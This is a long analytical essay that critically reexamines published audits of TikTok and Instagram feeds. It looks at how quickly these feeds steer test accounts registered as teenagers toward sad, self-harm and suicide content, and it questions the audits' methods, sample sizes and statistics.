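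The labels are broad too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not distinguish videos that encourage self-harm from videos about recovering from it. It argued that researchers often can't tell what a video's creator intended, and that a well-meant video can still distress people. Some of the examples it printed under self-harm show people trying to stop. The body image category included every video about weight loss, even healthy advice, though the researchers used the phrase "harmful content" only for eating disorders, self-harm and suicide.

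### A username and twelve times the self-harm

The study also included an experiment on usernames. Four of the eight accounts, which the researchers called "standard", had ordinary female usernames from a random name generator. The other four, called "vulnerable", had usernames containing a phrase about losing weight, because earlier research had found that Instagram users who promote eating disorders often choose usernames with related words. Both groups paused on and liked the same kinds of video, so the standard accounts are a control only for the username.

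| Videos shown to four accounts in 30 minutes each | Ordinary usernames | Weight-loss usernames |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
| Body image | 87 | 17 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |
| Total | 220 | 375 |

The report's claim that vulnerable teenagers get 12 times as many self-harm videos comes from the last category. The relevant videos shown to accounts with weight-loss usernames were also more severe as a group, with 20% about self-harm or suicide, compared with 3% for the other accounts. Six of the 39 suicide videos shown to the vulnerable accounts discussed a wish or a plan to attempt suicide.

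The other categories make it doubtful that the username caused this. If TikTok had treated the name as a sign of worry about weight, we would expect more videos about weight. Instead, body image videos fell by four-fifths, and eating disorder videos hardly changed. Perhaps the system has learned to associate such usernames with watching self-harm videos. But a feedback loop could produce the same totals if one or two of the vulnerable accounts got a self-harm video early by chance and then accounted for most of the 74.

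Figures for each account would help tell these explanations apart. If every vulnerable account had seen more self-harm videos than every standard one, chance would produce a split that clean only 2 times in 70. If one account had supplied most of the videos, the 12-fold difference would be weak evidence that usernames had an effect, but it would still show that a TikTok account could go from no self-harm videos to dozens in half an hour.

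### The nineteen-fold rise

*The Looks Trap* applied the method to boys and focused on looksmaxxing, an online trend in which young men try to change their appearance, sometimes by dangerous means. The researchers opened six accounts with a stated age of 13 and collected 6,781 recommended posts (Faisal, 2026, *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos*). One account received suicide or self-harm content within five minutes, and harmful looksmaxxing content appeared within eight minutes. In the second hour, seven in ten posts concerned body image or looksmaxxing, and the researchers judged that one in four broke TikTok's rules.

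The most quoted result is a 19-fold rise in recommendations about suicide and self-harm. This figure compares the second hour of the test with the first, as both Faisal and Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) explain. The Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, says the rise came "after researchers simulated worsening body anxiety", which could be misread to mean that anxious accounts got 19 times as many of these recommendations as other accounts.

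The accounts' behavior changed during those two hours. Pixel Magazine lists four kinds of video that the researchers paused on and liked: unproblematic workouts and supplements, general looksmaxxing, clearly harmful practices, and suicide and self-harm. The feed turned toward self-harm after the researchers themselves had moved to more harmful material. Faisal mentions only videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, which makes it sound as though the feed moved from fitness to self-harm unprompted.

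The 19-fold rise reflects changes in both what the accounts liked and what the feed served. It shows that TikTok kept supplying self-harm content to accounts that were registered as belonging to thirteen-year-olds and had shown an interest in such content. This is a serious failure, but it doesn't establish that the feed serves more extreme content than the viewer has shown interest in. The researchers could have tested that by having three of the accounts like nothing darker than workout videos for the full two hours.

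The rise also started from a small number. At one rule-breaking post every 29 seconds per account, the six accounts received about 745 in the second hour. If these included all the suicide and self-harm posts, the first hour could have contained at most 39 of them, or about 1% of the posts shown to the accounts. Posts about dangerous looksmaxxing practices, which were probably more common to begin with, only tripled between the two hours, according to Antipov (2026), in *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром*.

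Five of the six accounts received at least one post about suicide or self-harm, but only three ended up in what the researchers called a rabbit hole of such posts. With so few accounts, three out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. That rate is also only for accounts following this script, and the rate for boys who worry about their looks may be very different.

### Feeds that already had a history

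The highest percentages come from the Molly Rose Foundation, which had used its accounts to look up harmful topics before it measured their feeds. From November 2024 to March 2025, its researchers used accounts in the name of a 15-year-old British girl to collect and code popular posts under hashtags associated with suicide, self-harm and depression. In May and June 2025, they watched the recommended videos one after another and coded 97% of 300 Reels and 96% of 342 TikToks as likely to be harmful.

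The Molly Rose Foundation acknowledges that the earlier stage had "trained" the algorithms on its interest. Its figures therefore can't show how a user gets into such a feed, or how long it takes. They are evidence about what happens to a girl who is already in one, and whether anything the platform does would get her out. Over 300 consecutive Reels, almost nothing the platform did led the account out of that feed.

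The researchers counted a video as harmful if it promoted suicide or self-harm, referred to suicide methods, referred to thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or dwelt on hopelessness and misery in a way that could hurt someone who saw a lot of it. The categories overlap. On Instagram they came out as follows, next to the results of a similar exercise in 2023:

| Share of recommended Reels | 2023 (100 Reels) | 2025 (300 Reels) |
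|---|---|---|
| Promotes or glorifies suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% |
| Refers to suicide methods | 14% | 20% |
| Refers to thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 55% | 44% |
| Intense depression, misery and despair | 99% | 97% |
| Any of these | 99% | 97% |

The total is high because of the fourth category, Reels that express despair. The other three categories together cover between 44% and 72% of the Reels in 2025, so about a quarter to a half of all the Reels counted as harmful only because they expressed despair. An auditor with a narrower definition would have reported a much lower number from the same recording. But one Reel in five referred to suicide methods, which is alarming under any definition on an account supposedly belonging to a 15-year-old.

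The foundation interprets the two columns as a shift in harmful videos away from suicidal thoughts and towards methods. The samples are too small to support the claimed increase in videos about methods. The rise from 14% to 20% could easily be due to chance, even if the videos were independent of one another.

The popular posts that the researchers had collected under hashtags are a more informative comparison. The feeds contained a higher share of harmful material than someone would find by browsing those posts. On Instagram, 97% of the Reels feed was likely to be harmful and 20% referred to suicide methods, against 47% and 3% of the hashtag posts. On TikTok, videos promoting suicide and self-harm were three times as common in the feed as among the hashtag posts, and videos referring to methods were eight times as common. Part of the gap on Instagram may exist because the company policed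 search better than Reels. The foundation says that Instagram had blocked searches for every hashtag the foundation studied in 2023, and nobody had done the equivalent for Reels.

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, saying under-16s would no longer be recommended suicide and self-harm content. The foundation's account had a stated age of 15, so it should have been protected. Instagram also asked the researchers whether they found particular videos interesting. When they answered yes about a harmful one, Instagram told them to expect more like it for the next 30 days. TikTok had a similar feature. The researchers used these features repeatedly, which gave the apps a stronger signal of interest, but a depressed teenager could use them too.

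The tests ended just before Britain's regulator, Ofcom, began enforcing its child-safety rules for platforms, so the results can't show whether the rules have worked.

### What the companies reply

TikTok's main objection is that teenagers don't use the app in this way. Its spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, said so in response to *The Looks Trap*, Faisal reports, and the company added that six simulated accounts can't represent every teenager. It also pointed to the safety features in teen accounts and to keyword filters that parents can use. TikTok had also objected to *Deadly by Design*, according to Good Morning America's *TikTok pushes harmful content to teens every 39 seconds, new report claims*.

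Amnesty International does not presume that its accounts fully represent real behaviour, and the Molly Rose Foundation says it did not try to imitate how teenagers scroll. A tester who stops only for sad videos gives the system a far more consistent signal than a girl who also watches videos of football and her friends. About 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts that Molly Russell viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm, according to inquest figures cited by Amnesty. Comparison with the test feeds is rough, because she used an older version of Instagram and the inquest had its own definition of such content. But the coroner found that social media had contributed to her death, so a feed can be dangerous even when the share of such content is far below the 97% found in testing.

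In other respects the test accounts are less active than real ones. The French accounts showed interest only by rewatching videos, while a real user might also like, save and repost them and follow the people who made them. *Deadly by Design* covers an account's first 30 minutes, and by its own figures the average American viewer spends 80 minutes a day on TikTok.

TikTok's objection is weakest when the audit tests safeguards. The company says it tries to keep the feed from concentrating on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness, and a viewer who dwells on every sad video is the person who needs that protection. It failed on all three French accounts. That is enough to show that a child can't rely on it, but not that it never works, since a safeguard that failed only 37% of the time would still fail three times in a row in one test out of twenty.

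According to JURIST's *TikTok 'rabbit holes' still drive youth towards suicidal content* (2025), TikTok also denied wrongdoing in a lawsuit by French families, saying that it has 40,000 moderators and directs people who search for self-harm or suicide to mental health support. Support messages in search would not have reached Amnesty's French accounts, which got their videos from the feed. When Amnesty asked TikTok in March 2025 what it had changed since the first investigation, the company listed well-being measures, most of which it already had in 2023. It did not respond to the 2025 findings before Amnesty published them.

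Meta has disputed the labels. At the inquest, its spokesperson called the content Molly Russell saw "nuanced and complicated", and said it was important to let people with suicidal thoughts express themselves. This is a reasonable point about a single post in which somebody describes their despair, and many of the foundation's Reels were posts of that kind. The foundation would reply that the danger lies in the quantity, since a platform could leave all of those posts up without recommending 300 of them in a row to a 15-year-old.

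More scrolling by hand won't show how many teenagers end up with such feeds. That number depends on how many teenagers watch the way the test accounts do, and on how often the feed then responds as it did in the tests. Suppose it does so in half of cases, as for the suicide and self-harm content in *The Looks Trap*. If one teenage user in a hundred watches that way, 0.5% of teenage users will end up in a rabbit hole, and if one in ten does, 5% will. TikTok could use its viewing records to work out which is closer, but it gave no such figure with its objection.

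Surveys can roughly measure exposure, but not its cause. In the Molly Rose Foundation's *Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026), 57% of children with low well-being had seen high-risk content, compared with 15% of those with high well-being. This gap could arise because feeds respond to distress or because unhappy children look for such content themselves.

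## Automated accounts compared with control accounts

Scripts spare researchers the boredom and distress of scrolling for an hour a day, and one researcher can run dozens of copies at once. This makes it practical to add the control accounts that the hand-scrolled audits lacked. However, scripts are worse than people at recognising sad videos.

### One account's 224 videos

The Wall Street Journal set the pattern for these audits in 2021 with a video investigation of TikTok. It used "dozens" of automated accounts according to its own summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *How TikTok's Algorithm Figures You Out*, or more than a hundred according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*. The Journal gave each account an age, a location and interests, but never entered the interests into the app. According to the technology news site 9to5Mac, a script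 looked for hashtags and images related to those interests, stopped to watch the videos that had them, and replayed some.

The best-known account had sadness and depression as its interests. Less than three minutes in, it stopped for its first sad video, the 15th in its feed, and watched it twice. TikTok showed it a breakup video 23 videos later, and the account also lingered on the 57th and 60th videos, which were about heartbreak and emotional pain. At about the 80th video, TikTok began showing more videos about relationships, but the account swiped past most of them and lingered on videos about depression and anxiety. After 224 videos, or 36 minutes of watching, videos about depression and mental health struggles outnumbered those about relationships. From then on, 93% of the feed was about sadness or depression.

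This clearly shows a feed becoming concentrated, but it is weaker evidence that a feed leads people from heartbreak to depression, because the script was programmed to seek out depression content from the start. TikTok first inferred that the viewer wanted relationship videos, then adjusted its recommendations in response to the account's behaviour. The 93% figure also combines sadness and depression, so it doesn't show whether the videos became more severe.

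At 36 minutes, this result was among the fastest in the investigation. The Journal reported that TikTok had identified many accounts' interests in less than two hours, and some in less than 40 minutes.

According to IRE (2021), an association of investigative journalists, the Journal concluded that TikTok can work out what a viewer wants from how long the viewer lingers alone. The design supports that conclusion, since the accounts expressed their interests by pausing and rewatching. The investigation can't establish 9to5Mac's stronger claim that lingering is by far the most important of TikTok's signals, because accounts that only linger can't be used to measure how much a like or a follow would have added.

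TikTok replied that the bots did not behave like real users, but according to 9to5Mac, feeds soon narrowed even for bots with diverse interests. After a later bot test by the Journal, a TikTok spokeswoman said the experiment "in no way reflects the behaviors or experiences of real teens", as To Vima reported. In 2025, TikTok told Northeastern Global News that Amnesty International had designed its French follow-up "to reach a predetermined result". After the 2021 investigation, however, TikTok also said it had changed how people can control the algorithm, and eight state attorneys general opened an inquiry into the harms the Journal had described.

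### Forty accounts in two countries

Amnesty International ran a more careful audit in June and July 2023 with its technical partners, the Algorithmic Transparency Institute and AI Forensics. It set up 20 accounts in the United States and 20 that appeared to be in Kenya, all with a stated age of 13 so that TikTok would apply its protections for teenagers. Each account scrolled for just under an hour a day for ten days, which kept it within the 60-minute limit TikTok sets by default for under-18s.

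The accounts watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a list, and skipped it otherwise. They never liked, followed, commented or searched, because Amnesty didn't want to promote harmful videos to other users. Four groups had different lists:

| Group | What it rewatched | Share of US feeds with a mental health term |
|---|---|---|
| Broad interest | Videos with any of 150 mental health terms | Peaked at 40–55% between days 5 and 8 |
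| Narrowing interest | The same at first, then only videos with one of 64 darker terms | Reached a similar peak, but fell after day 5 |
| Mixed interests | Videos with any of the 150 terms or any of 480 general ones, such as pets and travel | Below 1% |
| Control | Videos with any of the 480 general terms | 2–4% in three of the five accounts |

The US results are more reliable than the Kenyan ones because they include all five accounts in each group. TikTok disabled nine of the 20 Kenyan accounts before their final session, possibly because Amnesty had used a virtual private network to make them appear to be in Kenya. Amnesty excluded these accounts, which left only two Kenyan accounts with a narrowing interest. If TikTok was more likely to disable accounts that behaved repetitively, the remaining accounts might differ from the disabled ones, though it is hard to say in which direction.

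The results still varied widely among those five accounts. Four of the US accounts with a broad interest had a day on which more than 60% of their videos carried a mental health term, while the fifth never reached 45%. Some accounts first peaked after 500 to 600 videos, in their second or third hour, while others took 1,500 to 2,000 videos. An audit that stopped after two hours could have found a strong effect or almost none, depending on the account.

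Amnesty considered its sample too small for statistical testing and only described the results, but it could have made a stronger claim. It reports that mental health terms appeared in at least 20% of all the videos shown to the US accounts with a broad interest, and the highest share it gives for a control account is 4%. Two groups of five would separate this cleanly by chance less than 1% of the time. Amnesty ran the groups in parallel from the same location, so the obvious explanation is that the feed responded to the rewatching, even though the accounts gave no other signal.

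### Two results missing from the headline

Amnesty's main claim was that after five or six hours, almost half the videos shown were related to mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as were shown to accounts with no interest in mental health. *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed risks pushing children and young people…*, a summary on the website of the European digital rights network EDRi, repeats both figures but omits two results in the full report that complicate this claim.

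The accounts with mixed interests showed almost no effect. Mental health terms appeared in less than 1% of the videos in their US feeds and 0.4% to 1.4% of those in their Kenyan feeds. Three of the US control accounts received a higher share, although the control accounts never rewatched a video for its mental health terms. Amnesty suggests that some of the videos in the control feeds may also have carried a general term or simply been popular.

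The mixed result is the best support in the audit for TikTok's objection. Accounts that watched a mix of videos, including the occasional sad one, didn't get feeds full of sad videos. But these accounts showed very little interest in mental health. They scrolled through a few hundred videos an hour, and with only 1% of those about mental health, they had two or three an hour to rewatch. Videos that matched the 480 general terms were probably much more common. No account tested the very different signal that a teenager would send by spending half her time on sad videos and half on pet videos.

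Amnesty had some accounts switch to a narrower interest in videos with darker terms, to imitate a child who engages with increasingly extreme videos. In the US feeds, the share of mental health videos fell after the switch. Amnesty found that in four of the five accounts, the darker terms appeared in less than 1% of recommendations both before and after the switch, so the accounts had almost nothing left to rewatch. Without rewatching to signal an interest, the feeds moved to other subjects.

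This counts against the idea that a feed intensifies automatically. For the first half of the test, these accounts rewatched everything on the broad list, and mental health content came to fill about half of their feeds. If the system had a built-in tendency to move from sadness to something worse, the darker terms should have become common by then, but in four accounts out of five they hadn't.

The comparison between automated accounts is weaker evidence about what would happen to a person. Amnesty noticed that some of the most extreme videos about self-harm and suicide had no description or hashtags and seemed to be linked by shared sounds. A distressed teenager might watch these videos, but a script that reads descriptions would skip them. The feed could also have become darker in ways the list didn't record.

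The fall in the US feeds also shows that skipping these videos reduces how many appear, at least when a script skips every one. "Luis", the student in Manila, told Amnesty that his feed stayed sad even on days when he felt happy. Perhaps he was still stopping for some of the sad videos.

In Kenya, the average for mental health videos stayed steadier after the switch. Only two accounts were left in that group, so the average mostly reflects one that was already in a strong rabbit hole.

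### What the reviewers found

Amnesty also had three people independently code 540 videos. The videos came from 20-minute samples taken on days one, six and ten from four accounts, one American and one Kenyan from each of the broad and narrowing groups. The reviewers judged 17% of the videos from the first day to be potentially harmful, and 44% of those from the tenth.

Amnesty's totals suggest that most of the rise came in the last four days, although Amnesty calls it a steady progression. Across all three days, 27% of the videos were potentially harmful. If each day supplied a third of the sample, the share on day six would be about 21%. This timing does not match well with the mental health terms, which peaked in the US feeds between days five and eight.

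One account could have strongly influenced this result. The sampled Kenyan account from the narrowing group was one of the two surviving accounts, and Amnesty doesn't say whether it was the one that showed the strong rabbit hole effect. If it was, and it supplied a quarter of the videos on day ten, it could have contributed up to 25 of the 44 percentage points.

The reviewers used nine categories of potentially harmful video, which Amnesty developed with feedback from public health researchers at Harvard and psychologists in Nairobi:

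| Category | Videos | Share of all 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Lived experience of anxiety, depression or self-harm, without romanticising it | 68 | 13% |
| People in emotional distress | 23 | 4% |
| Dramatic descriptions of trauma, suffering or suicide | 22 | 4% |
| Glamorising, romanticising or trivialising depression, self-harm or suicide | 15 | 3% |
| Loneliness or inadequacy as hopeless or deserved | 8 | 1.5% |
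| Plans for self-harm or suicide, or explanation or encouragement of either | 5 | 1% |
| Depression, self-harm or suicidal thoughts as inescapable | 4 | 0.7% |
| Misinformation about mental health | 2 | 0.4% |
| Traumatising imagery | 0 | 0% |
| None of these | 393 | 73% |

Nearly half of the potentially harmful videos showed people talking about their own experience. Many viewers would call these videos honest, and some would find them helpful. Excluding them lowers the potentially harmful share of the sample from 27% to 15%.

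Amnesty's defence is that it was studying the effect of seeing many such videos. It describes all nine categories as potentially harmful "when amplified at scale" and acknowledges that psychologists disagree about the value of people sharing their experiences online. This position is reasonable, but it means that the 44% measures how much of the feed fell into these categories, not the share of videos that would be dangerous on their own.

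The most severe category made up about 1% of the sample. At the speed these accounts scrolled, that is still one or two videos an hour, and TikTok believed the account holders were 13. TikTok's rules ban videos that promote suicide or self-harm or share plans for either, so most or all of the five videos in this category probably shouldn't have been on the platform.

The coding could also have helped answer whether the videos became more severe if Amnesty had published daily figures for each of the nine categories, but it gives only their combined share. That share could have risen from 17% to 44% even if the mix of categories was the same on day ten as on day one. Separate figures might still not have settled the question, since five videos in the worst category are too few to show a trend.

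### One list with two jobs

Amnesty used the same 150 terms to decide which videos the accounts rewatched and to measure how their feeds changed, so the main result is partly circular. If TikTok only matched hashtags, the measure would rise even if every new video were cheerful. If darker videos without hashtags replaced sad videos that had them, the measure would fall even though the feed had become worse.

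The human coding offers a way out, because the reviewers judged the videos themselves. Amnesty's percentages work out at roughly these numbers:

| | Coded potentially harmful | Coded not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Has a listed term | 71 | 44 |
| Has no listed term | 76 | 349 |

Of the videos with a listed term, 62% were potentially harmful. So were 18% of those without one. If p is the share of a feed that has a listed term, the potentially harmful share should be about

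0.62 × p + 0.18 × (1 − p)

For the US feeds at their peak, p was between 40% and 55%, which gives a potentially harmful share of 36% to 42%, or about two videos in five. Amnesty's "almost one in two" is therefore somewhat high for the fifth and sixth hours. The true share may be higher than the formula gives, because the 18% comes from all three sampled days, and a video without a listed term is more likely to be sad in a feed that already contains many sad videos.

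The formula does not work for the control accounts. If 3% of a control feed had a listed term, the formula would predict that 19% of the feed was potentially harmful, which is hard to believe for an account that watches pet and travel videos. The 18% comes from accounts that had been rewatching mental health videos, whose feeds contained many sad videos that the list had missed. Nobody coded the control feeds, so the equivalent figure for them is unknown.

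The claim that interested accounts received ten times as much potentially harmful material is based on a count of videos with listed terms. The audit doesn't show whether the difference in potentially harmful videos was smaller or larger. Amnesty used a circular measure to compare interested accounts with control accounts, and didn't apply its non-circular measure, manual coding, to the control accounts. Coding 180 videos from the control feeds would have fixed this with a third of the work of the original coding, but Amnesty says it lacked the capacity for more manual coding.

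### The same machinery with gaming and food

To judge whether TikTok treats sadness differently, we need to know how strongly its feed responds to an ordinary interest. Baumann and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They ran 42 accounts in the United States between June and August 2024, with a third set up to show interest in gaming, a third in food and a third in both. Most ran for about a week and watched 2,000 to 3,500 videos.

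Gaming videos made up about 3% of the feeds of accounts interested in food, and food videos about 2% of the feeds of accounts interested in gaming. Compared with the 67% and 52% that the interested accounts received, the ratios are roughly 20 for gaming and 30 for food. Amnesty's ratio of ten is smaller than both, which suggests that feeds respond to an interest in sad videos much as they do to other interests.

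TikTok says it has systems to limit sad videos in the feed. If they worked well, an interest in sadness should produce a much weaker response than an interest in gaming. The lower ratio for sadness is only weak evidence of this, because Baumann and colleagues' accounts gave TikTok much stronger signals than Amnesty's did. They liked the videos and followed their creators as well as rewatching them. A fair test would run one script on both subjects in the same weeks.

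The speeds are also hard to compare. Baumann and colleagues measured when the feed began to shift, which took 66 videos for gaming, while Amnesty reported when it first peaked, which took at least 500. A feed can begin to shift long before it peaks, so these numbers don't show that TikTok responds more slowly to an interest in mental health than to one in gaming.

The audit by Baumann and colleagues also has a circularity problem, because the same labels determined both what the account did and how the researchers counted each video. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled videos as on or off topic from their descriptions and hashtags. The circularity probably has little effect on the gaming results, since a video tagged as gaming usually is about gaming.

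The experiment also had trouble with TikTok's bot detection. It was meant to include accounts with no interests, which would have been the closest thing to an ordinary control. TikTok removed those accounts during the experiment, so the two remaining groups had to serve as baselines for each other.

The averages don't show how the results changed over time. The first three gaming accounts, which started in early and mid-June, received 53% to 55% gaming videos, while the two that started in late July received about 90%. The script and the subject were supposedly the same, and Baumann and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the result can change this much in seven weeks, comparing their figures with Amnesty's from the year before is risky.

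The accounts with two interests, gaming and food, help explain Amnesty's mixed group. In 12 of the 14 accounts, one subject ended up with more than three times as many videos as the other. Gaming was the larger subject in 11 accounts and food in the other three. One account received 91% gaming and 2% food, while another with the same instructions received less than 1% gaming and 81% food. An early lead may be enough to decide the outcome, since the account then has more videos on that subject to rewatch.

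In Amnesty's mixed accounts, pet and travel videos started far ahead of sad ones, which never caught up. A similar early lead could also explain why the Journal's bots with diverse interests ended up with narrow feeds. This suggests that what a teenager with several interests ends up seeing may depend partly on luck and on what she watches first. Amnesty's five US accounts are too few to rule out that sad videos sometimes overtake the other topics. If that happened in 45% of such accounts, a sample of five would still include no cases about one time in 20.

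Even in the gaming feeds, about a third of the videos remained off topic, but they were scattered almost at random, so a viewer would typically see only one or two before the next gaming video. The next video was about gaming 67% of the time after an off-topic video and 68% of the time after a gaming video. If a sad feed works the same way, the unrelated videos in it may do little to interrupt the mood. Amnesty looked for interruptions in its own feeds and found none large enough to reduce the risk.

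As the gaming and food feeds became more concentrated, their videos also had fewer likes. The Journal had seen view counts fall in the same way. It reported that TikTok starts new accounts on very popular videos that moderators have vetted, and 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok’s Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal* concludes that accounts which leave the mainstream encounter more videos that are less vetted and more disturbing. Feeds could therefore intensify even if the system did not favor dark material, because an obscure, unvetted video about self-harm is more likely than a similar cooking video to be one that a moderator would have removed.

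## Replayed watch histories: separating the algorithm from the user

Suppose a test account stops for every sad video, and an hour later its feed is full of them. The algorithm may have served more sad videos than the account's viewing warranted, or it may only have matched each rise in the account's interest. In the audits so far, the viewer's behaviour and the feed changed together, so it is hard to tell which happened.

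*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) treats a recommender system as an unknown function with two inputs: what the platform knows about the account, such as its stated age, and the account's history, meaning everything it has been shown and how the viewer reacted. The output is the probabilities for what comes next. The history contains the system's own earlier outputs, so if two accounts have different histories, their feeds may differ because of the platform, the viewers, or the loop between them. To isolate the platform's part, an auditor has to keep the viewer's behaviour the same and change one thing at a time.

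### Copying an account

Kaplan and colleagues control an account's history on TikTok with a method they call cloning. They took an account that had watched cooking videos and sent TikTok the same record of watching and skipping from four new accounts. To check that the clones matched the original, they requested each account's next 200 videos without reporting any reaction to them, a step they call fetching. Scrolling through the feed would have changed it, since every second of watching counts as a signal. All four clones received far more cooking videos than three accounts with no history, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

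Clone accounts that start out alike can then behave differently. Any difference that appears after the split comes from that behavior or from chance. Kaplan and colleagues used this method to compare skipping a topic with marking it "Not Interested".

In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead reversed the behaviour of a single account. They trained software to imitate two real viewers of Chinese short-video apps and let it watch 400 videos. For the next 400, it reversed each choice to linger or move on. They scored the change in the mix of video categories from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, the score was 0.29 for one imitated viewer and 0.11 for the other, so the second feed hardly changed. However, no account kept its original behaviour for all 800 videos, so we don't know how much the mix would have changed without the reversal.

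### Amnesty's replay experiment

Amnesty International applied cloning and fetching to sad videos in 2025, with help from Levi Kaplan and Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University. The researchers started with the watch history of one of the French accounts that a researcher had scrolled by hand. They replayed its first 150, 200, 250, 300 or 393 videos on new accounts, also with a stated age of 13, spending as long on each video as the original account had. They then waited 30 minutes for TikTok to update its estimate of the viewer's interests and fetched 201 recommendations per account, without sending any further signals.

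Two accounts replayed each length, which makes ten. The total was 12 with the baseline accounts, which watched only harmless videos.

Each length of history gives one point on the graph described earlier. The graph compares the share watched with the share recommended, and its diagonal marks where the two are equal. Amnesty gives figures for two of the five points.

| Sad videos watched, as a share of the history | Sad videos among the recommendations | Ratio |
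|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | almost 13% | 2.6 |
| 7.6% | 16% | 2.1 |

Both points lie well above the diagonal, and Amnesty says the graph as a whole shows a clear over-emphasis on sad or depressive videos. The accounts made no choices while the researchers collected the recommendations, so the increase can't come from the viewer's behaviour during that time. Popularity doesn't explain it well either, because the sad videos had fewer views and comments than the harmless ones.

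This is more direct evidence than any of the scrolling audits could provide that TikTok's feed steers viewers as well as responding to them. But a point above the diagonal doesn't by itself show that the feed was responding to what an account had watched. A feed that served everyone 13% sad videos, whatever they had watched, would also produce a point above the line at 4.9%. TikTok does show sad videos to people who haven't asked for them, since all three hand-scrolled accounts were shown some in their first five minutes. The upward slope shows that the feed was responding, as would any gap between the replayed accounts and the baseline. The graph marks the baseline, but Amnesty's text doesn't give the figure.

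### Self-harm videos got a weaker response

A second graph covers videos about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Amnesty reports less personalisation for these videos and doesn't claim that the feed over-emphasised them. It says that an upward trend matters "even with the points falling below the dotted line", which suggests that at least some of the self-harm points fall below it. At those points, the feed would have recommended a smaller share of these videos than the account had watched. The axes stop at 8%, so the recommended share was probably never higher than that.

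In Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*, a TikTok spokesperson uses this result to point out that 95% of what the bots saw had nothing to do with self-harm. That leaves one video in 20 related to self-harm, on accounts with a stated age of 13, and this figure doesn't include the sad videos.

The difference between the two graphs matters because a feed can recommend more sad videos without recommending more severe ones. In a hypothetical example, 5% of the videos in a watch history are sad and another 4% are about self-harm, while 13% of the recommendations that follow are sad and 3% are about self-harm. The topic's total share grows from 9% to 16%, which is concentration, but self-harm falls from 44% of the topic to 19%, which is the opposite of intensification.

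This result can be true even though the hand-scrolled accounts' feeds grew darker over three or four hours. The replays measure one response to a fixed history, while the researcher scrolling by hand rewatched suicidal videos as they arrived and so kept adding to the history. A feed that returns slightly less self-harm content than the history contains can still show a lot of it to someone who never skips any.

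Amnesty's graphs compare sad videos only with sad videos, and self-harm videos only with self-harm videos. A parent would probably want to know whether a child who watches only sad videos will start to get videos about self-harm. The replays can't show this because the source history contained both kinds. But cloning makes a test easy to design. The researchers could remove every self-harm video from the history, replay the rest, and count how many self-harm videos appear in the feed.

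### How far to trust the two points

All ten replays used a single history, produced by one researcher following one rule. Replaying it on more accounts would reduce the noise in TikTok's responses to that history, but wouldn't show how TikTok responds to other people's histories. The tests also covered only France. Sapiezynski told Northeastern University's news site that a repeat in the United States might find much less suicidal content, because TikTok may spend more on moderating videos in English.

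The order of the videos is a less obvious problem, because the 4.9% is an average over the whole replayed history and the source account's feed became sadder as the researcher scrolled. If a history of 300 videos contains 15 sad ones, all in the last 100, the average is 5% but the share in the most recent third is 15%. A system that gives the most weight to recent viewing could then recommend 13% sad videos without escalating beyond what was recently watched, and the point would still be far above the diagonal. Replaying the same videos in shuffled order would show how much the order matters.

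Accidental skips also push the points upward, because a sad video that the researcher skipped by mistake counts toward the share recommended but not the share watched. Amnesty's cautious labelling has the opposite effect, because a recommended video didn't count as sad if the reviewers disagreed.

When the researchers downloaded the new accounts' histories from TikTok, 10% to 15% of the videos that the accounts had played were missing. The accounts meant to have watched 150 videos had 132 on record, and those meant to have watched 393 had 355. Amnesty couldn't explain the gap. Mosnar and colleagues had a similar problem when exported data suggested that TikTok's recommender might be ignoring their accounts' likes and follows in some tests. Amnesty counted only the videos in the download. If the recommender also used the missing ones, at least about two-thirds of them would have to be sad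 to bring the 4.9% point down to the diagonal, which seems unlikely.

Other videos were gone from TikTok before the replay began, possibly because their creators or the company had removed them. If moderators took down the worst ones, the new accounts replayed a milder history than the original. Amnesty cites the missing videos as one reason potentially harmful content never exceeded 21.4% of the recommendations. That was far less than in the hand-scrolled feeds, where up to half the videos were sad within 20 minutes. Amnesty adds that a real user's phone may send TikTok more information than the automated setup did. Northeastern University's article says the manual and automated accounts were shown similar amounts of potentially harmful content, but Amnesty's figures don't support that.

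With the wider margins of error worked out earlier, the 13% could be off by about 11 percentage points either way, more than the point's distance from the diagonal. The case for over-emphasis therefore depends on the pattern across all the points, not on any one of them.

### If the viewer watches whatever comes

Amnesty measured one step, from a watch history to the next batch of recommendations, in which the share of sad videos rose from 4.9% to 13%. A rabbit hole takes many steps, and this result doesn't show what would happen to a viewer who watched all the sad videos in that batch, then all the sad ones in the next, and so on.

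The simplest assumption is that the response follows a straight line through the two published points:

share recommended = 7.6% + 1.11 × share watched

Each batch becomes the history for the next. But a curve that flattens out fits the two points equally well:

share recommended = 27.5% × share watched ÷ (5.5% + share watched)

The table also includes a straight line for a second measurement of 15% instead of 16%, a difference of four videos out of 402.

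| Share of sad videos | Straight line | Straight line, second point at 15% | Flattening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting history | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| First batch | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Second batch | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| Third batch | 32% | 23% | 21% |
| Fourth batch | 43% | 27% | 22% |
| Long run | 100% | 36% | 22% |

The same data are therefore compatible with a feed that levels off at about a fifth sad videos and with one that ends up showing only sad videos. The feed levels off where the share of sad videos it recommends equals the share in the watch history, and both published measurements used histories with too few sad videos to show where that happens. To find that level, researchers would have to replay histories in which 20%, 40% or 60% of the videos were sad.

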